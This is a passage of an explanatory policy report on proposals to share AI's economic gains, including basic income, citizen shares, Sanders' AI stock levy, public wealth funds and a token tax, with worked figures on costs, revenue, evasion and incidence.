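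Suppose 20 companies can each save $20,000 a year by replacing one worker with AI, and each displaced worker then spends $40,000 less. If one company automates, the lost sales are spread evenly across all 20, so it loses only $2,000 in sales and gains $18,000 overall. If all 20 automate, each saves $20,000 but loses $40,000 in sales. Each company therefore has a reason to automate, even though together they lose more in sales than they save.

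The example overstates the problem, because a lost sale costs a company less than its full price, and because owners and AI companies spend or invest at least some of the savings. Demand falls only if they spend less of the money than the workers would have. To the extent that they do, this is a reason to prefer cash to shares that people can't sell, since families can spend cash immediately. But it doesn't show that a UBI is the right remedy. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation, so that companies bear more of the cost they impose on one another. Santens supports the tax but disagrees with them about UBI.

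He also argues on moral grounds that a basic income is a dividend owed to everyone, because AI models learned from what people wrote and did. If he is right, the argument supports citizen shares at least as well as cash, because people who helped build something might reasonably expect to own part of it.

Some in the movement share that concern about ownership. Mureithi warns that powerful companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of disruption while a few people keep the gains. This warning is close to Jensen's complaint that cash leaves people outside the economy, but Mureithi concludes that a basic income must come with a fairer distribution of wealth.

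### A regular income or a single grant

Philosophers debated whether to give people cash or capital long before anyone proposed giving them shares in AI companies. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made the best-known case for a basic income in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argues that people are truly free only if they have the means, as well as the right, to do what they might want to do. For example, a worker who couldn't afford food after quitting has the right to quit but not the means. Van Parijs wants society to give the most to those with the least of this freedom, so he supports the highest unconditional income that an economy can sustain.

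But a lump sum also gives people means. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving every young American adult $80,000 to spend on college, a business, a home or anything else. A 2 percent annual tax on wealth would fund the grants at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay theirs with interest when they died.

Van Parijs prefers a regular income because it protects people throughout their lives. Someone who loses a grant on a failed restaurant at 23 has none of it left at 50, but a basic income would continue regardless of their mistakes. He also worries that equal grants would give people unequal freedom, because young people with wealthy, well-informed parents would get better advice on how to use $80,000 and could recover more easily if they lost it.

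Ackerman and Alstott reply that a free society should trust adults with their own decisions, including bad ones. Young people already make choices about education, work and children that they can't easily undo. In their view, a monthly check encourages people to think about that month's spending, while a large grant encourages them to plan their lives. They would add a basic pension in old age to protect people who end up with nothing.

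They also argue that the grant offers more options. If $80,000 earns 4 percent a year after inflation, its owner can draw about $270 a month forever, which amounts to a small basic income. But someone who receives $270 a month can get $80,000 now only by borrowing against future payments, and many supporters of basic income would forbid that to keep the money from going to lenders.

This is a good reply for someone who can predict which skills will be useful, but AI weakens it by making that harder to predict. A 21-year-old might reasonably spend the whole grant training for a profession that AI takes over ten years later. A regular income would continue after that.

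If people could sell their shares immediately, Bridgewater's plan would resemble Ackerman and Alstott's grant, split into smaller amounts. It would be closer to Van Parijs's regular income if they could never sell.

### Objections to a basic income

Mureithi (2026) acknowledges in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* that cost is a major political obstacle. Advocates reply that the headline cost includes money that people receive and then return in taxes. For example, a government could pay three people $12,000 each and fund the payments with a 30 percent income tax.

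| Income | Basic income | New tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

The program nominally costs $36,000 but moves only $12,000 from one person to another. Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach use roughly this method to estimate that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, or around $850 billion a year, down from over 9 percent of GDP half a century ago. The reply is sound but incomplete, because the government still has to collect the full $36,000, and voters would see a new 30 percent tax.

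In the table, the person earning $80,000 receives a payment but loses twice as much in tax, which also answers critics who object to sending checks to people who don't need them. A program that paid only the poorest person $12,000 and billed only the richest would leave all three with the same incomes as in the table. However, this defense requires the tax, because a billionaire would keep the check under Musk's plan to create the money instead.

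An equal payment also falls far short of a lost wage, and taxes can't fix that. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance can pay each person more because they go to fewer people, which is a good reason for Amodei and Anthropic to put them first. UBI advocates can reply that these programs miss people who never found a first job or whose hours and pay have shrunk. UBI is therefore useful as a minimum income alongside these programs, but it is a poor substitute for them.

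Critics also expect people to work less. A basic income does discourage work by letting people afford more unpaid time, but it also removes a penalty in many existing benefits, which shrink as people earn. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages, someone who takes a job paying $1,000 a month is only $500 better off. A UBI recipient keeps the whole payment and loses only the tax on the wage, though the higher tax discourages other people from working more.

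Evidence from trials suggests that regular payments lead people to work slightly less. Low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than a comparison group, according to Mureithi. Fewer hours mean less output when employers can't find enough staff, but if AI has permanently reduced the demand for labor, which is Amodei's condition for a UBI, people who choose to work less leave more of the remaining jobs for others.

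Jensen raises the last objection, that people who live on government payments depend on politicians. Advocates answer that nearly everyone depends on somebody. A worker without savings relies on an employer who can stop paying them at short notice, and an income that continues without the job gives the worker the power to leave. A UBI also gives officials less control over individuals than conditional benefits do, because nobody has to prove they deserve it.

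This answer works better against means-tested welfare than against shares, and a cut in payments becomes more dangerous as wages shrink. A worker who lost a $12,000 payment today would usually still have a salary, but might have no other income in the economy Musk predicts, where work is optional and most income comes from the Treasury.

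## Other ways to share the gains: stock levies, public funds and existing programs

Sanders' stock levy would put half of each large AI company's stock in a public wealth fund. Other proposals include smaller funds that AI companies would help set up, a jobs program, and relying on the existing welfare state and taxes.

### Sanders' stock levy

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it, but it is still the most detailed alternative to Bridgewater's plan because Sanders has published the full legal text.

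American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company would have to pay the levy by issuing new shares, rather than using existing ones, until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100, and an investor who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

The table compares the levy with buying half the company at the market price, assuming the company is worth $1,000 and neither plan changes its value.

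| | Sanders' stock levy | Purchase at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the public receives | 100 new shares | 50 existing shares |
| Total shares afterwards | 200 | 100 |
| Price per share | $5 | $10 |
| Value of the public's shares | $500 | $500 |
| What the earlier owners have left | $500 in shares | $500 in shares and $500 in cash |

The public ends up with $500 in shares either way, but under the levy the existing shareholders bear the whole cost. Buying shares would also take much longer. Even if the token tax raised $600 billion every year, the government would need almost 12 years to buy the $7 trillion in shares that Sanders expects to collect at once.

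The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts (sales before costs) from AI. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* defines AI business broadly, including data centers, chips and other computing hardware, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the levy would also hit Nvidia, Tesla and Dell, which were in business long before OpenAI and Anthropic.

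Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. That would be very difficult for a company like Google, which uses AI models throughout its search engine. According to the sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the seller, to help the tax authorities find companies that owe the levy. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to give the government 60 percent.

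The fund's seven commissioners would vote its shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. Because the levy would take half of every class of stock, it would also take half of any founders' shares that carry extra votes. The fund couldn't outvote all the other shareholders combined, but it could block any decision that needed a majority. Its directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

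### What the fund could pay

Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus running costs. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calculates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. That is about right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 342 million people.

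However, the payment isn't guaranteed. Congress would have to approve the spending, and it could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

The fund might also struggle to find the cash. The bill doesn't ban it from selling shares, but it does forbid any payment that would require a sale. If the fund sold nothing, the money would have to come from dividends. Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, they would have to pay out $700 billion, roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2025. Many AI companies pay no dividends.

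The fund would therefore probably have to sell some shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent after a decade. It would still be the largest shareholder in most of the companies. If the companies' value grew by more than 5 percent a year, its remaining shares would be worth more than the original stake.

Sanders' office also says that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies fell in value, which is only partly true. Taxpayers wouldn't owe anything, because the government wouldn't have borrowed or spent money to get the shares. But the fund would bear half of any loss, and if the companies lost half their value, the annual payment would fall to about $500.

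### The original design

Sanders based the bill on the work of law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in stock. They don't recommend a rate, but they say the government shouldn't receive a controlling stake. The 50 percent stake in Sanders' bill is the largest possible without a majority.

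Supporters of stock levies prefer stock to cash partly because young technology companies often lose money for years while they grow. A tax on profits collects nothing during that time, even if investors value the company at hundreds of billions of dollars. A company can pay in stock immediately, without using the cash it needs for salaries or computing.

A stock levy also reaches owners the United States can't easily tax. If a Saudi state fund owns part of an American AI company, the new shares issued for the levy reduce its stake by the same proportion as everyone else's.

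The professors consider giving the shares directly to the public, which would compensate people for lost work and the use of their data, and would be a benefit people notice. But they prefer a public fund, which could use its votes to demand safer or less discriminatory AI. Someone who cares mainly about income could instead combine the professors' tax with Bridgewater's distribution, and the government wouldn't need a token tax to buy the shares.

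Bearer-Friend and Polcz have changed their views on selling the fund's shares. In the original design, the fund would keep its shares and borrow against them when it needed cash. That would preserve its votes, but the fund would have to repay the loans even if the shares crashed. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they write that a fund as large as Sanders' could regularly sell shares without losing its influence.

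AI companies and their shareholders would almost certainly challenge the levy in court, arguing that the government was taking private property, for which the Constitution requires fair payment. The professors reply that Congress can tax without compensation, and that taxes need not be in cash. In 1929, the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells. The hard legal question is whether company stock is interchangeable enough to count as an ordinary tax payment. The argument that it is works well for publicly traded shares, since anyone can look up their price and sell them in seconds, but is weaker for shares in a private company.

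### Investment and startups

Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that people would invest less in AI if they expected a levy to shrink their stakes, but think this is a smaller problem than the harms the levy would address. A levy on existing companies also can't undo past investments, since the data centers already built would remain and only their ownership would change.

A stock levy could lead investors to expect another one, and Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* warns that they might move their money before that happened. The levy in Sanders' bill isn't strictly a one-time tax, which gives them a specific reason to worry. Whenever a company issued more shares after the first payment, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

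This would make it expensive to raise money by selling stock. Suppose a company sells $100 of new shares to build a data center. The fund always owns half the company, so private shareholders as a group receive only half of any value the data center adds. The new investors need shares worth $100 in return, so the data center must add $200 to the company's value before the existing private shareholders break even. Without the levy on new shares, it would need to add only $100.

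Companies could avoid this cost by borrowing or by investing their profits. But young AI companies often have no profits, and heavy borrowing makes them more likely to fail. The rule would also apply to shares that companies give their employees as pay. At a rate of 5 percent, the same data center would need to add only about $105, so the damage to investment depends heavily on the rate.

The levy could also discourage startups from increasing their sales. A startup with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its stock. If investors valued the company at $10 billion, crossing the threshold would cost its shareholders $5 billion. Its founders might hold back sales, or sell the business for cash to a larger company that had already paid the levy. The levy could therefore help large AI companies buy their rivals, even though it is meant to reduce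 their power.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest two ways to protect startups. Congress could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as Sanders proposes, or tax only a few systemically important AI developers. They also mention rates that rise in steps, which would help more than an exemption alone because a startup that crossed the revenue threshold might owe 2 percent of its stock instead of 50 percent.

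The levy could also reduce its own revenue. Reason argues that the bill would depress the valuations behind Sanders' $7 trillion estimate. If AI companies lost 30 percent of their value, the annual payment would drop from about $1,020 to about $720 per person.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, adds that government directors at rival companies would all have the same goals. The bill bans the fund from coordinating competitors, but coordination would be hard to prove if the directors had all been told to pursue the same goals. Former White House lead AI adviser David Sacks called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

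The case for a stock levy is strong if AI makes existing owners very rich for work that would have happened anyway, but much weaker if the country still needs those owners to finance new companies. A modest levy that exempts later share issues would capture some of the gains while discouraging investment much less.

### Funds that AI companies support

Sam Altman proposed an annual stock levy in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, five years before Sanders' bill. Each year, his American Equity Fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of privately owned land, in cash. Every adult citizen would receive cash and shares from the fund each year, to use as they liked.

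Altman estimated the payments at about $13,500 per adult a year within a decade. He assumed US companies, then worth about $50 trillion, would double in value. A 2.5 percent levy on $100 trillion would raise $2.5 trillion, or $10,000 for each of 250 million adults, and a tax on land would provide the rest. The payment would be much larger than Sanders' because the tax would apply to large companies in every industry, as well as land.

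An annual levy would take less than Sanders' at first but more eventually. The original owners would lose half of their stake in about 27 years and keep losing 2.5 percent of what remained every year after that. Altman acknowledged that companies might respond by paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it. Like Bridgewater's plan, his fund would give people shares of their own, but it wouldn't pay the existing owners for them.

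OpenAI's April 2026 proposal is much vaguer. It calls for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and the many businesses that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

This broad portfolio is the proposal's main advantage over a fund that holds only AI stocks, for the same reason that shares in the whole stock market would protect citizens better than shares in the leading AI companies.

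OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves open the most important question, which is how to pay for the fund. Policymakers and AI companies would work that out together, and until they agree on a source of money, the fund can't promise anyone a payment. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

AI companies could donate stock. President Trump confirmed in June that he was talking with technology executives about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and said he was considering dividend payments, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*. The talks had gone on for more than a year, and a person familiar with them said Anthropic wasn't taking part. OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of its stock, and Altman has suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering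 a Stake in OpenAI*.

The table shows what such stakes could pay if the government distributed 5 percent of their value every year. The calculations use a value of $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly what both were seeking when they prepared to go public.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Annual payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of every company in Sanders' estimate | $7 trillion | About $1,020 |
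| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic only | $1 trillion | About $150 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders' estimate | $700 billion | About $100 |
| 5% of OpenAI only | $50 billion | About $7 |

OpenAI's donation alone would give each American little more than the price of a cup of coffee a year. The second row also shows why Sanders defines AI companies so broadly. Excluding chipmakers and other large technology companies, as Reason would, removes most of his $1,000.

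Because each company would decide how much to give, nobody could call donations an unconstitutional taking, and they would frighten investors less. Small stakes could also grow. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold, its donation would be worth $500 billion.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the companies would expect something in return, such as weaker regulation. They call the arrangement a form of bribery and warn that this administration or the next could unwind a private contract. Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* that a tax passed by Congress would be more transparent and democratically accountable. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's objection would be somewhat weaker if Congress approved the deals and published the terms.

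The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes other options for the administration, including company board seats for government representatives, targeted taxes on the industry, and federal funding in exchange for stock. The last is close to the version of Bridgewater's plan in which the government buys newly issued shares.

The British Labour politician Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so a British stock levy on local AI companies would capture only a small part of the industry's gains. To own a larger part, Britain would have to buy foreign shares with money from other taxes.

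### Jobs, welfare and ordinary taxes

Some proposals would give people neither shares nor a basic income. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sponsors a bill that would tax AI tokens to fund jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. Osmonbekov reports that the bill is meant for a future in which AI causes mass unemployment.

A job can replace most of a lost wage and gives people something to do, but public jobs are expensive. If a token tax raised $600 billion in a year and each job cost $70,000 in pay and materials, the money would fund about 8.6 million jobs, enough for less than a third of the 29 million workers in Bar Dea's forecast. Many displaced workers would also need retraining, since a former accountant can't immediately build houses or care for frail people.

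Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, argued in the online magazine *The Argument* that the welfare state already supports people without work. More than half of Americans don't have jobs, because they are children, retired, disabled, studying, caring for relatives or unemployed. Families and public programs support most of them. If AI puts more people out of work, the government could expand those programs without inventing a new kind of payment.

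This approach directs help to people who have lost their income, and the government could start quickly because the agencies already exist. But American unemployment insurance usually ends after about six months and replaces less than half of a typical wage, and Social Security depends on payroll taxes, which would raise less money if wages fell. The welfare state would need longer and larger benefits and more revenue from profits, so even under Bruenig's argument the government would still need to tax the people who gain from AI.

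It also doesn't rule out public ownership. In 2018, Bruenig himself proposed a national wealth fund in which every adult would own one share that they couldn't sell. The fund would pay them a dividend on top of ordinary benefits.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors broad taxes with few special rules, opposes taxes aimed at AI. Businesses replace labor with many kinds of technology, and a tax on only one of them favors the others. If a warehouse can save the same amount with an AI model or a conveyor belt, a token tax gives it a reason to choose the conveyor belt even when AI would do the job better. Congress would also have to decide what counts as AI, and companies would redesign their products to fall outside the definition.

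Taxes already collect part of the gains. If an AI company earns $100 in taxable profit, the federal government takes $21 in corporate income tax. With Sanders' levy, the public would also own half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50. Supporters of ordinary taxes can argue that if Congress wants more than $21, it should raise the corporate rate for every company.

The weakness of this position is timing, because corporate income tax collects little from companies that are losing money or deducting large investments, while their shareholders may already be very rich on paper. Ordinary taxes also favor investment over work, but Congress could fix that with a broad tax on profits or consumption, which would raise money from AI without counting tokens.

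### How the proposals compare

The table covers the proposals that would pay people or provide them with work or services.

| Proposal | Source of money | What people receive | Who holds the votes | Can people sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater's citizen shares | 35% token tax | Shares in leading AI companies | Not reported | Not reported |
| UBI as Amodei describes it | Tax on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains tax | Regular cash | No shares | No shares |
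| Sanders' fund | 50% stock levy | Cash, public services or both | Federal commission | No, but the fund can |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's original design | One-time stock levy at a rate set by Congress | Cash, shares in the fund or public services | Board of the public fund | The fund keeps its company shares; rules for individuals left open |
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Annual 2.5% levy on large companies and land | Cash and shares | Left open | Yes, once they receive the shares |
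| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Left open | Possibly cash from the fund's returns | Left open | Left open |
| Trump's talks with AI companies | Donated shares | Possibly cash dividends | Not settled | Not settled |
| Casar's jobs bill | Token tax | Jobs and public services | No shares | No shares |
| Bruenig's expanded welfare state | Ordinary taxes | Benefits for people without work | No shares | No shares |

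## Can a tax on AI usage raise the money?

Bridgewater's share plan and Casar's jobs bill both rely on a token tax, and the government could also use one to fund cash payments. In each case, the government would first have to collect the tax from customers and AI companies that have good reasons to avoid paying it.

### How the government would collect it

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe a system for collecting a tax on AI usage. The AI company would add the tax to each bill as a percentage of the price and send it to the government of the country where the customer is. With a 35 percent tax, an American who bought $100 of AI would pay $135, and the Treasury would get $35. If the customer were in Greece, Greece could tax the sale, even if the model ran in Virginia.

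The hard part of taxing AI usage is checking the bills, because only the AI company can see everything its model does. Irwin and colleagues list several ways it could cheat. It could split the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the tax authorities. It could bill for an expensive model while running a cheap one. It could also misreport the tokens its model produces while reasoning, which the customer never sees.

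They would therefore require cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, to check the token counts that AI companies report. Providers already record how much computing each client uses. A provider would first compare the reported count with its own logs. If it couldn't verify the count, it would charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on standard prices instead of the prices they report. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its systems to outside auditors.

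Nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so only the last would work for now, and it could expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company like Google that runs its own models in its own data centers, but that company would be checking itself.

These problems matter less if the tax is a percentage of the price. An auditor then needs to know how much the customer paid, not how many tokens the model produced, and tax authorities already audit sales. Casar's bill would tax either tokens or revenue, according to Osmonbekov. Auditors would need to count tokens only if the government charged a flat amount per token, or if the AI had no separate price.

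### A flat charge or a percentage

A basic flaw in a flat charge per token is that AI companies decide what a token is. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, point out that different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and that companies can change their method. A company that redesigned its model to fit twice as much text in each token would halve its tax without changing the service. The same sentence can also take more tokens in one language than in another, so a flat charge would tax some customers more for the same work.

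A flat charge has the advantage of not shrinking as AI gets cheaper. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested charging less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to ranbeer's newsletter post *taxing the machine*. The post puts the market at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. Charging the full 50 cents would raise $9 billion a year on that volume. Raising $600 billion a year at that rate would take about 67 times as many tokens.

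A tax on AI usage could raise the money, but a flat charge per token becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 percent to a price of $10 and doubles a price of 50 cents. The tax would therefore fall most heavily on the cheapest models, and Congress would have to keep adjusting it.

Revenue from a percentage tax depends on total spending, so if the price of a token fell by 80 percent, customers would have to buy five times as many tokens to keep tax revenue the same. Irwin and colleagues overlook this when they argue for taxing tokens instead of computing operations. They note that if a company made its model twice as efficient, a tax on operations would raise half as much for the same work, while a token tax would raise the same amount. That is true of a flat charge per token, but they recommend a percentage, which would also raise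 less if the company cut its price.

A percentage is still the better choice, because it is harder to manipulate and needs fewer adjustments. Bridgewater's 35 percent levy appears to work this way. Weinberg uses a 10 percent rate, which he compares to employers' payroll tax. On the same spending, that would raise about $171 billion instead of $600 billion.

### Testing the $600 billion

The $600 billion that Hedgeweek attributes to Bridgewater could mean revenue for 2030 alone or a total over several years, so both interpretations need testing.

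Either way, customers would have to spend about $1.71 trillion before tax. That is about 34 times OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Other companies also sell AI, so the table uses three possible figures for taxable spending in 2026. It shows how fast that spending would have to grow if the tax began in January 2027.

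| Taxable AI spending in 2026 | Yearly growth needed to raise $600 billion in 2030 alone | Yearly growth needed to raise $600 billion over 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (OpenAI's sales alone) | 142% | 108% |
| $100 billion | 103% | 68% |
| $200 billion | 71% | 33% |

OpenAI has recently grown faster than any of these rates. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). But AI companies would need to keep growing rapidly for four years, and OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed in October and November. Jensen himself warned in July that the leading AI developers' growth was at risk.

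The tax could plausibly raise $600 billion in total over four years, and raising that much in 2030 alone is ambitious but not absurd. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would not invest $650 billion in 2026, as Jensen forecast, unless they expected customers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Spending of $1.7 trillion would be 2.6 times that investment, and about a tenth of what US employers now spend on pay and benefits. If customers spend that much, AI is probably doing much of the work employees do today. If AI displaces few workers, the tax will raise far less, but fewer people will need help.

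The estimate also depends on whose spending counts. A tax on customers in the United States wouldn't apply to sales abroad. If half of the AI companies' sales were abroad, worldwide sales would have to reach $3.4 trillion.

Exempting businesses would reduce revenue even more. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, such as a person's own chatbot subscription, because taxing the AI that companies use in production could discourage investment. If businesses made three quarters of all purchases, the exemption would cut the $600 billion to $150 billion. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would also pay no tax on that AI, although this is the kind of use Bridgewater most wants to tax. Irwin and colleagues also want the tax to remove companies' incentive to choose AI over people, but they don't resolve the conflict between this aim and the exemption.

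### How customers would react

Even if $1.71 trillion is the right forecast for AI spending without a tax, customers would buy less at higher prices. Suppose AI companies pass on the whole tax and customers keep their total spending at $1.71 trillion. Customers would then get $1.27 trillion of AI, 26 percent less than without the tax, and the tax would raise $444 billion.

Economists measure this reaction with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is *e*, revenue is $600 billion divided by 1.35 to the power *e*.

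| Elasticity | Customers' reaction | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They buy as much as before | $600 billion |
| 0.5 | They buy slightly less | $516 billion |
| 1 | They keep their total outlay fixed | $444 billion |
| 2 | They cut their total outlay | $329 billion |
| 3 | They cut it sharply | $244 billion |

If optimists about AI are right, the lower rows of the table are more likely. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because they found so many new uses for cheaper power. If people likewise spend more on AI in total as it gets cheaper, the elasticity is above 1, and a tax that makes AI more expensive would raise less than $444 billion. Irwin and colleagues would respond by delaying the tax until AI had transformed the economy, but Bridgewater wants to act soon.

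The government would also lose revenue from other taxes. A business that pays $35 in token tax can deduct it from its profits, which lowers its corporate income tax by $7.35. If profitable businesses paid the whole token tax, collecting $444 billion from it would raise total revenue by only about $350 billion.

### Ways to avoid the tax

HedgeCo.Net reported that critics doubt the government could meter AI use in practice. Their strongest example is a company that runs AI on its own machines. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The user pays for chips and electricity but gets no bill for tokens. If a company can buy AI for $100 or do the same work on its own computers for $120, it will buy. With a 35 percent tax, buying costs $135, so the company switches to its own computers and the government collects nothing from it.

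Irwin and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and suggest an international registry of advanced chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Governments would need years to build such a system. They could more easily tax the chips when companies buy them, or the electricity that data centers use. Wamhoff and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a fee on that electricity, although companies that generate their own power could avoid having their use metered. Chip and electricity taxes would reach companies that run their own models, but neither is closely related to how much work the AI does.

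An AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its headquarters or data centers to a low-tax country, because the tax depends on where the customer is. Its customers could avoid the tax more easily. An American bank, for example, could hire a firm in Manila that uses untaxed AI to answer account holders' questions. The government could tax such imported services, but it would have to estimate how much of their value came from AI.

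Smaller countries also have to worry about retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its technology companies. The risk of retaliation could stop Greece from introducing a token tax, but it is a much smaller problem for the United States.

AI inside other products may be the hardest to tax. Suppose an accounting program costs $50 a month and uses $5 of AI. A 35% tax on the whole price would be $17.50, mostly on ordinary software. A 35% tax on the AI alone would be $1.75, which the government could collect when the software company buys tokens from OpenAI. But if Google adds its own AI to its own email service, there is no sale between companies to tax. Google could call the AI free and charge more for storage.

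A standard rate could fill this gap by taxing Google as if it had bought the AI from someone else. The government would then have to estimate token use again, with methods that researchers haven't perfected. Until it could, the tax would favor large companies that own both the model and the product, adding to the concentration that worries Jensen.

### Who would pay

Bridgewater's plan would tax AI usage, but the companies that pay the tax to the government may not be the ones that bear its cost. Economists use the term "tax incidence" to describe who bears the cost of a tax.

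When data centers are full, AI companies bear most of a new tax. Suppose customers will pay $100 for the existing capacity. After the tax, they still pay $100 in total, but the company keeps only $74. It has already bought the chips, so it would rather accept $74 than leave them idle.

This can't last if the company needs $95 to cover the cost of new chips, electricity and financing. It stops building data centers until growing demand pushes its price back up to $95, and customers then pay $128 including the tax. The tax therefore shifts from AI companies to their customers over time. Competition from cheaper models speeds this up, because companies with thin margins can't absorb much tax. Irwin and colleagues compare the likely result to tariffs, which importers often pass on, and worry that people on tight budgets would stop using AI. They treat the size of the effect as an open question.

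AI companies would still lose business. In the example where customers keep their spending fixed, the companies pass the whole tax on to them but sell $444 billion less.

Businesses that buy AI would pass part of their costs on to their customers. If the whole $600 billion ended up in consumer prices, the average adult would pay about $2,200 more and receive the same amount in shares. The plan would then resemble compulsory saving for the average person. It would still help poorer people, because someone who spent half as much as average would pay about $1,100 for the same $2,200 of shares.

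The tax also causes losses that raise no revenue. A clinic might be willing to pay $120 for an AI service that costs $100. If the tax raises the price to $135, the clinic won't buy it, so it loses a benefit worth $20 and the government collects nothing. If customers spent the same total amount whatever the price, these losses would come to about $70 billion, or 16 cents for each dollar of tax revenue. That is a moderate loss if the AI would have done no harm, but reducing its use might be beneficial if it would have put people out of work.

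### Whether AI work has a tax advantage

Bridgewater justifies the tax mainly by arguing that the tax system favors AI over human workers. Payroll taxes clearly do, since employers pay them on wages but not on AI, but the tax treatment of investment is more complicated.

Wamhoff and colleagues compare a business that spends $500,000 on a machine with one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years. The first business can deduct the whole cost in the year it buys the machine, while the second deducts $50,000 a year. At a tax rate of 21 percent, each eventually saves $105,000 in tax, but the machine's owner gets it all immediately. At 5 percent interest, the employer's ten annual savings are worth about $85,000 today, about $20,000 less than the machine owner's.

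This advantage depends on how the business pays. If it buys the machine with cash, it deducts the price when it pays, as the employer does. If it borrows, it deducts the price years before it repays the loan, and it can usually deduct the interest too. Wamhoff and colleagues therefore discuss limits on both interest deductions and immediate write-offs.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known estimate of the overall gap between US taxes on labor and on equipment and software in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated an effective tax rate of roughly 25 to 34 percent on labor. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law, which let businesses write off equipment immediately. That provision began to phase out in 2023, but the 2025 tax law made immediate write-offs permanent, so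 the 5 percent figure is a better guide to the present.

If both rates were shares of what the business pays, a token tax of about 28 to 43 percent would close the gap. Bridgewater's 35 percent is near the middle of that range. But the lower rate applies to equipment and software that a business owns. Many companies instead rent AI by the token and deduct the bill when they pay it, as they do with wages. The write-offs go to whoever buys the chips, so the customer benefits from them only through lower prices.

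A token tax also isn't necessarily the best way to correct a tax advantage for machines. Acemoglu and his colleagues would rather lower taxes on labor and raise them on capital, which they estimated would increase employment by about 4 percent. They see a tax on automation as a second choice for a government that can't make those changes. Bridgewater's suggestion to use the revenue to cut workers' taxes is closer to their first choice than its plan to buy shares is.

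### A tax to prevent layoffs

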